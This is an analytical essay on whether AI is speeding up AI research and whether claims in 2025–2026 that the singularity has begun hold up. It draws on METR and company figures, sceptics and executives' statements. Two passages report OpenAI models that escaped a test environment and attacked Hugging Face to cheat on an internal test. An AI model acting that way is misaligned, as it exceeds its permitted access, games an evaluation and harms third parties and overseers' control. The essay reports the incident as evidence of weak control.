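The dispute over Anthropic's early-warning threshold shows why access matters. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a fuller, unpublished version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, though Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July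 had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not say that anyone had observed its current models crossing the threshold, so the statement is a forecast and adds little to METR's measurement.

### Work done and progress made

Companies can count what their AI systems do much more easily than they can measure its value. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

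The second figure is a remarkable change for five months, but its direct effect on speed is limited. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the other 74%, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the remaining work, which could raise the total speedup well above that. But the tasks AI does could be ones that were easy to hand over and not very important, and its share of the work doesn't measure either effect.

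Estimates of how much more productive researchers would have to become to double overall AI progress differ by almost a factor of ten. Anthropic has said the gain would have to be roughly ten times as large as the one it observes among its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this, and guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. The disagreement is mainly about how far progress depends on labour rather than computing power, which also determines whether a software explosion is possible.

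In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of its employees provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Lines of code are no easier to interpret. Kwa, who works at METR, tried to use the growth in Anthropic's code to infer how much more productive researchers had become. If researchers originally spent half their time on other work, and that work strictly limited their coding, even instant coding could at most double their output of code. A larger rise would suggest that the other work had sped up too. A reader objected that when code is easier to produce, a team can also test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. This objection seems right, so the amount of code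 is a poor guide to the pace of research.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. Before June, the agents' combined running time was less than the total time people worked. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

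These figures measure activity, and an agent can run all night without producing anything useful. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with them. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the available computing power had also grown significantly. People intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities.

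OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November. It estimated that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, twice the share in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. If such work stayed this hard to automate, it would be the kind of bottleneck that Chan's equation leaves out.

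The rate at which agents succeed at tasks is a better measure of research progress than their hours of running time, but it still depends on which tasks researchers choose to give them. As agents improve, people give them harder tasks, which can hold the success rate down. Researchers may also learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly, which would push the rate up.

### A speed-up that came earlier

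AI progress had already sped up once before the speedup that METR attributes mainly to AI. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster that October. These changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

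A new training method invented by people can therefore nearly double the pace. The acceleration that METR measured in 2026 is not, by itself, evidence of a feedback loop. The claim that AI caused it depends on Anthropic's internal evidence, most of which the company withheld.

The index also leaves out a lot of what research involves. In November 2026, Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

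The most capable systems are also hard to measure with public tests. METR had too few tasks longer than 16 hours to find the limit of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so it could report only that the model handled tasks of "at least" that length. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development in any case, and that this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. That is correct, so the public depends on what the companies choose to release.

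### The sceptical case after a year

At the end of November 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compared the idea of an intelligence explosion with the record of 2023 to 2025 and found no support for the idea. No AI system had improved itself in a sustained, open-ended way without human help. Experiments that tried to produce this gave modest gains for one or two cycles and then stalled. People had thought of every major new design. El Louadi also argued that a real feedback loop should make each improvement cheaper, whereas companies were spending more and more on smaller improvements.

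Two of the charts behind this case are weak. One shows AI improving along a smooth line without acceleration. El Louadi explains that he calculated this line from the growth of computing power and a formula that turns computing power smoothly into performance, not from test results. It therefore could not have shown an acceleration even if there had been one. Epoch's index, which uses test results, shows a large acceleration a year and a half before he wrote.

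The other chart compares rising spending with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Annual research spending grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain in the best score fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so once the best models score around 90%, gains of 16 points a year are impossible, however fast AI is improving.

The claim that people supply all the ideas is also partly out of date. Chan and colleagues describe an AI system that found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts, and others that in some situations predicted more accurately which research ideas would work. An automated pipeline proposed ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be somewhat lower than at a main conference. None of these results is a new design for AI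 as a whole.

El Louadi's strongest point, that nobody has yet shown a loop that sustains itself, still holds. The relevant test, from a 2026 study by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, is whether AI could keep speeding up AI progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues conclude from the study that the gains have not reached this level but are probably getting close. The acceleration at Anthropic doesn't pass the test, because the company's outside inputs were not held fixed.

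The evidence on compute is also mixed. METR thinks AI labour has made Anthropic's models improve faster than the growth of training compute explains. If so, computing power does not yet strictly limit progress. But when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August for security reasons, the computing power used on them fell by 59% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of what was freed. This suggests that researchers have more experiments to run than their chips can handle, so a shortage of chips could quickly hold up a much larger AI workforce.

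On the evidence available in December 2026, the sceptics are right that an intelligence explosion has not begun, but their case for treating it as a remote speculation is weaker. A year ago there was little sign of AI speeding up AI research. Now an outside evaluator with access to a leading company believes that AI accounts for most of a twofold acceleration. This makes the loop the best reason so far to take the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously. Whether the loop will run away depends on r after full automation, how small experiments can get and how short a round can get. Nobody has measured any of these well.

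### Enhancement after the explosion

Human enhancement does not cause this kind of explosion. In Chan's equation, human labour drops out once AI does all the research. Before then, enhancing researchers would add comparatively little labour. If a company made each of its 3,000 researchers twice as productive, it would gain the equivalent of 3,000 more, whereas the lowest estimate of its potential AI workforce is two million.

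An intelligence explosion could lead to human enhancement. Chan and colleagues expect it to bring medical cures forward by years or decades, along with new kinds of engineering such as building materials atom by atom. But they warn that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers set up supply chains and companies satisfy regulators. A treatment for ageing would face all of these hurdles. As with Moderna's Covid vaccine, designing it faster would save little time if the trials took as long as before.

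In a note they call more speculative, Chan and colleagues mention that AI might help society adapt to the risks by accelerating the development of brain-computer interfaces, which could let people think and coordinate much faster. The interfaces would have to arrive in time to help, and an intelligence explosion that compressed years of AI progress into months could be over before their first safety trial.

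## Claims in 2025 and 2026 that the singularity has begun

Measurements of AI research don't yet show an intelligence explosion, but since early 2025 the heads of several AI companies have announced that the singularity has begun or is about to begin. They rarely say which kind of singularity they mean.

### Who said what

Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI and the implant maker Neuralink, posted on 23 February 2025 that "We are on the event horizon of the singularity" (Klainerman). LaPresse (2026) reported, when xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, that he had said on a podcast in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity", a point of no return. At the end of that month he called Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post to one another, "the very early stages of the singularity". Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where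 AI agents talk*, points out that people may have written some of the most sensational posts or told their bots what to write.

In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that it was so far much less weird than it ought to be. He went further in *Sam Altman*, an interview that Morse (2026) released on 25 July 2026, saying, "We're now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a message about the same incident and other advances. But on 6 December, in another podcast, Altman said humanity was "on the eve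 of the singularity", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*.

Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, ended Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He and his colleagues had debated the line. He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that by "singularity" he meant "the era that we're in". Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports his forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities, could arrive within four years. A month after the conference, he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people would recognise the foothills only in ten years. He thought AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster.

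The table sorts these claims by the sense that fits them best.

| Date | Speaker | Where we are | Sense of "singularity" | Human enhancement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Musk | On the event horizon | Unclear | Not mentioned |
| June 2025 | Altman | Past the event horizon | Accelerating change, driven partly by AI research | Some people will "plug in" to computers |
| January 2026 | Musk | Inside | Accelerating change | Not in the reported remarks |
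| May 2026 | Hassabis | In the foothills | Accelerating change | Not mentioned; he hopes to cure diseases |
| July 2026 | Altman | Inside | Intelligence explosion, as ABC News understood him | Not in the reported remarks |
| July 2026 | Musk | Inside | Unclear | Not mentioned |
| December 2026 | Altman | On the eve | Intelligence explosion and prediction horizon | People "will get smarter" |

Other company leaders are more careful. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). His co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that companies "might soon" build a system smart enough to develop its own successor, but he avoided declaring that anything had begun.

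Between July and December, Altman went from saying that the world was inside the singularity to saying that it was the day before it, even though AI kept improving. His 2025 remark is easier to reconcile with the later one, because an astronaut falling into a very large black hole would cross the event horizon, without noticing anything odd, before reaching the singularity. But nothing that crosses an event horizon can turn back. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits make sense only if the point of no return still lies ahead.

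### A ceiling that rises with human intelligence

Altman explained the proposal in the December interview. He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better versions of itself, would go well for people. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he wanted governments to limit how far AI may outstrip human intelligence, so that people could still understand the future and predict it well. Altman treats the prediction horizon as something regulators could prevent, whereas Vinge had treated it as something that happens to humanity.

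He didn't think the cap had to be permanent, "because I think people will get smarter". Enhancing human intelligence would therefore also allow machines to become more intelligent. If the law allowed machines to be twice as capable as the most capable people on some agreed measure, making those people 10% more capable would raise the cap by 10%.

Altman did not explain how people would get smarter, and the cap's effect depends heavily on the method. If the gains came from embryo selection, the cap would rise about once every 25 years. If a person with an AI assistant counted as a smarter person, each better assistant would raise the cap for the next one, and the cap would restrain very little. His 2025 essay suggests a third possibility, fast links between brains and computers, which he imagined arriving after a breakthrough in materials science. In that case, AI would have to produce the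 enhancement first.

### What an observer could check

The claim that the singularity has begun is easiest to test if "singularity" means an intelligence explosion. That requires a loop in which AI improves AI largely without people, and the loop doesn't yet run that way. Axios noted that in August 2026 people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing centres. METR's later measurements at Anthropic don't show a self-sustaining loop either.

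Klainerman distinguishes several things that people call self-improvement. DeepMind's AlphaZero got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, but its designers fixed how it learned. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the software that lets a language model work as a programmer and tests each change, so it can get better at making further changes. AlphaEvolve proposes improvements to algorithms, including some that engineers use to train the model inside it. Each system improves one part of the process, and people supply the rest.

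He compares the remaining task to making a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Biologists have produced many of the components, but reactions that work separately can fail in the same test tube. This is a good reason not to simply add up partial successes. But the comparison is imperfect, because chemists have to get a whole cell working before it can do anything, whereas AI companies already have a working loop with people in it. They can replace the people one task at a time while the loop keeps running.

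The mathematical results are the most impressive evidence of what AI can do. Altman predicted in a 2025 essay that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of "novel insights", and he was right. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open question in mathematics, in November. In July the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. Klainerman called this irresponsible, but the forecast looks more plausible now than it did then.

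Klainerman has a better point about what a proof shows. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, with a theory of symmetry that changed algebra. AI could become very good at work like Abel's before it could do work like Galois's. Even if a machine did both, that would not show that an intelligence explosion had started, unless its discoveries also made the next machine better.

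In the Hugging Face attack, the two models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked the company to cheat on an internal test. Brian Jackson, an analyst, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could shut them down. In his view, a singularity would require an AI with its own goals and the means to sustain itself.

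None of the three senses of singularity requires machines to disobey people. A perfectly obedient machine could design a better obedient machine, and the intelligence explosion would be just as fast. The attack is therefore good evidence that companies have trouble controlling their models, but very weak evidence about a singularity. Moltbook is also very weak evidence, because although a network of chatting bots resembles Vinge's idea of a network that wakes up, these bots were not designing their successors.

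Altman said in December that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029. In the same conversation, he predicted that the common cold would disappear and that people in 20 or 30 years would not believe how bad life is today. He expected the order of discoveries to be unpredictable but called the trend certain. He may be wrong about all of it, but his forecasts show that he doesn't believe we have reached a prediction horizon, and at most he finds the individual steps unpredictable.

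In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, written in the summer of 2026, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus tested the claims against several definitions and found that they failed every one. He noted that nobody had merged with a machine, as Kurzweil's definition requires, and that people could still switch the systems off. He also used ten tasks from a bet about whether AI could match the best humans, and by his count AI could do at most two. His count came before the mathematical results of the autumn, and his standard is Good's very demanding one. AI's failure to meet that standard is little evidence about whether an explosion is close, but it does rule out the claim that one has already finished.

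### Daily life, work and medicine

A technological singularity would have to change daily life as well as laboratories. When Altman declared in 2025 that the takeoff had started, he admitted that robots were not walking the streets, that people still died of disease and that most people didn't talk to AI all day. Of these three, AI use is changing fastest, since more than a billion people now use it.

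The evidence about work is mixed. ABC News reported in July 2026 that employers in industries from technology to airlines had attributed thousands of recent job cuts to AI. That is a small share of US layoffs, which exceed a million in an ordinary month, and employers may find AI a more flattering explanation than weak sales. At about the same time, according to a *Wall Street Journal* passage that Marcus quotes, large employers had begun adding staff again, and some executives cited the cost and limitations of AI as the reason. Both reports can be true of different companies, and neither describes a radically changed labour market. The payroll figures for young workers in occupations exposed to AI are more worrying.

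Medicine has changed less than mathematics. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine announced that it had given the first patient in a new trial rentosertib, a drug it had created with generative AI to treat a progressive lung disease. Sanders reports that the trial is to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks. The full results can't arrive before about September 2027, however quickly AI designed the molecule. Rentosertib treats a disease, so even complete success would not enhance anyone in the transhumanist sense. Altman expects great progress in medicine but conceded that experts disagree about how far AI can speed up biology while experiments are slow and data scarce.

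He also said that gross domestic product might fall as AI made things cheaper, even while life got much better. If so, the economic tests for a singularity would miss it.

### Slow diffusion

The best-known case for expecting slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They separate three stages that people often treat as one. Researchers improve the methods, companies turn them into useful products, and people and organisations then change how they work. The last stage can go only as fast as habits, training, law and management change.

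Their historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. They gained much more when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, with new layouts and differently trained workers. That change took about forty years. Hospitals, courts and airlines have an additional reason to adopt new technology slowly, because mistakes there can kill or ruin people.

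Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why user counts can mislead. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A billion users is therefore weaker evidence that the world has changed than it may seem. Use has grown a great deal since then, so those percentages are out of date, but people can still try a tool without reorganising their work around it.

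The usual reply is that AI would cross a threshold in capability before daily life crossed one. In its survey of the claims, Axios observes that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take much longer to reach everyone else. An AI company can use a new model for its own research the day it is ready, without having to persuade a hospital or a regulator first.

This reply is sound, although it implies that the singularity has not yet happened to most people. It limits what the slow-diffusion argument can prove, because the forty years spent rebuilding factories are weak evidence of how quickly software can improve software. The claim that "we are in the singularity" is wrong as of December 2026 if it means that human life has already changed fundamentally, but there is a much better case that the cause of such a change is now at work inside a few companies.

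Machines could also bypass slow institutions by doing the work themselves. Altman imagines people building the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots then mining the ore, driving the trucks and running the factories to make more. This process would depend less on customers' habits, but it would still need land, permits and electricity, and nobody has built anything close to it.

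### What AI researchers expect

Company heads are a small and unusual group, so it helps to compare their views with those of ordinary researchers. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question presented an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A little over half of those who answered gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. Majorities had also done so in earlier surveys, going back to 2016.

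Researchers took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously well before AI was doing much research. Their answers don't support the claim that one has begun, because the question assumed machines far more capable than those of 2023. Their dates also deserve little weight, because they depended heavily on how the question was worded. On average, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked about fully automating every occupation, which ought to happen at roughly the same time, the date was 69 years later, in 2116.

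### Religious hope

Some scholars are more interested in why people believe in the singularity than in whether it is coming. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that writers such as Kurzweil and Moravec follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In that pattern, a perfect world will soon replace the present, badly flawed one, and the faithful will live there in purified bodies, with uploading taking the place of resurrection.

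Kurzweil has said many things that such critics can cite. He extends his law of accelerating returns back to the beginning of the universe, expects intelligence to spread from Earth and "saturate" the cosmos, and calls the singularity our destiny. According to Fisher and Severini, he answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

The religious reading, unlike the technical arguments, explains why forecasts of superhuman machines so often come with promises of endless life. Good did not mention ageing in his argument, but people who hope to escape death have a reason to join the two ideas, and to prefer a forecast date within their own lifetimes. The anthropologist Abou Farman, in *On Not Dying* (2020), looks for the source in secular culture instead. If nothing follows death, technology is the only remaining hope of escaping it. Hughes, himself a transhumanist,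 has accepted that hopes of a coming perfect age can distort people's judgement, though he thinks they can also move people to do useful work.

The reading fits Kurzweil much better than Hassabis, who talks about agents and protein structures. It also doesn't establish whether the forecast is true. Around 1930, Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a tiny beginning. Some physicists distrusted the idea because it resembled Genesis, but astronomers accepted it when they found the radiation that such a beginning would have left behind.

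### Commercial promotion

When xAI closed a funding round, Musk declared that the singularity had arrived. Hassabis mentioned the singularity at the end of a two-hour product launch. Electrek (2026) interprets Musk's claims as an attempt to tie Tesla to the excitement about AI while its car sales fell for a second year. It adds that he predicted AGI by 2025 and moved the date to 2026 when AGI didn't arrive.

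Commercial motives explain the timing and the confident wording rather well. They explain Altman's call for limits less well, since a cap would restrain OpenAI too, although it might also hold back competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, has accused company heads who warn about AI of wanting regulations that keep new rivals out. Executives could therefore have a commercial motive for warning about AI as well as for promoting it.

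A speaker's motive for making a claim makes their testimony weak evidence for it, but not evidence against it. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the singularity has begun, and company heads would announce it 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, an announcement should raise that estimate to only about 11%. Testimony that goes against the speaker's interests, or evidence that an outsider has measured, should change the estimate much more.

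### A story of inevitability

Fisher and Severini see the dispute over AI mainly as a disagreement about history. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". The strong version of this view holds that the transformation is bound to happen, and the weak version that it is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. They argue that both sides rely on assumptions that expertise in AI can't settle, including assumptions about how far ahead anyone can forecast and what shape technological progress takes over centuries.

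They trace the strong version back to well before computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to formulate a "Law of Acceleration". He later applied it to thought and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Altman announced the takeoff that same year, which is only a coincidence, but Adams shows how easily people can take the growth of something, such as coal extraction, as a sign that they are living just before the curve turns vertical.

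Fisher and Severini may underrate measurement. When they wrote in January 2025, whether AI speeds up AI research was largely a matter of opinion, but outside evaluators have since begun to measure the effect. They are more convincing on why companies race towards something their own leaders fear. Managers who believe that somebody will certainly build superintelligence see stopping as pointless and coming second as dangerous. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that AGI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a race to the bottom.

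Believing that a singularity is inevitable can therefore help bring it about, which religious hope and advertising do only indirectly. Companies that expect a singularity spend more to reach it first, and their spending produces more capable machines. Altman's call for limits departs from the belief in inevitability because it assumes that people can choose how far to go. He asks for limits that all the companies share. Rivals could overtake a company that slowed down alone, and this pressure convinced Vinge in 1993 that nobody would stop.
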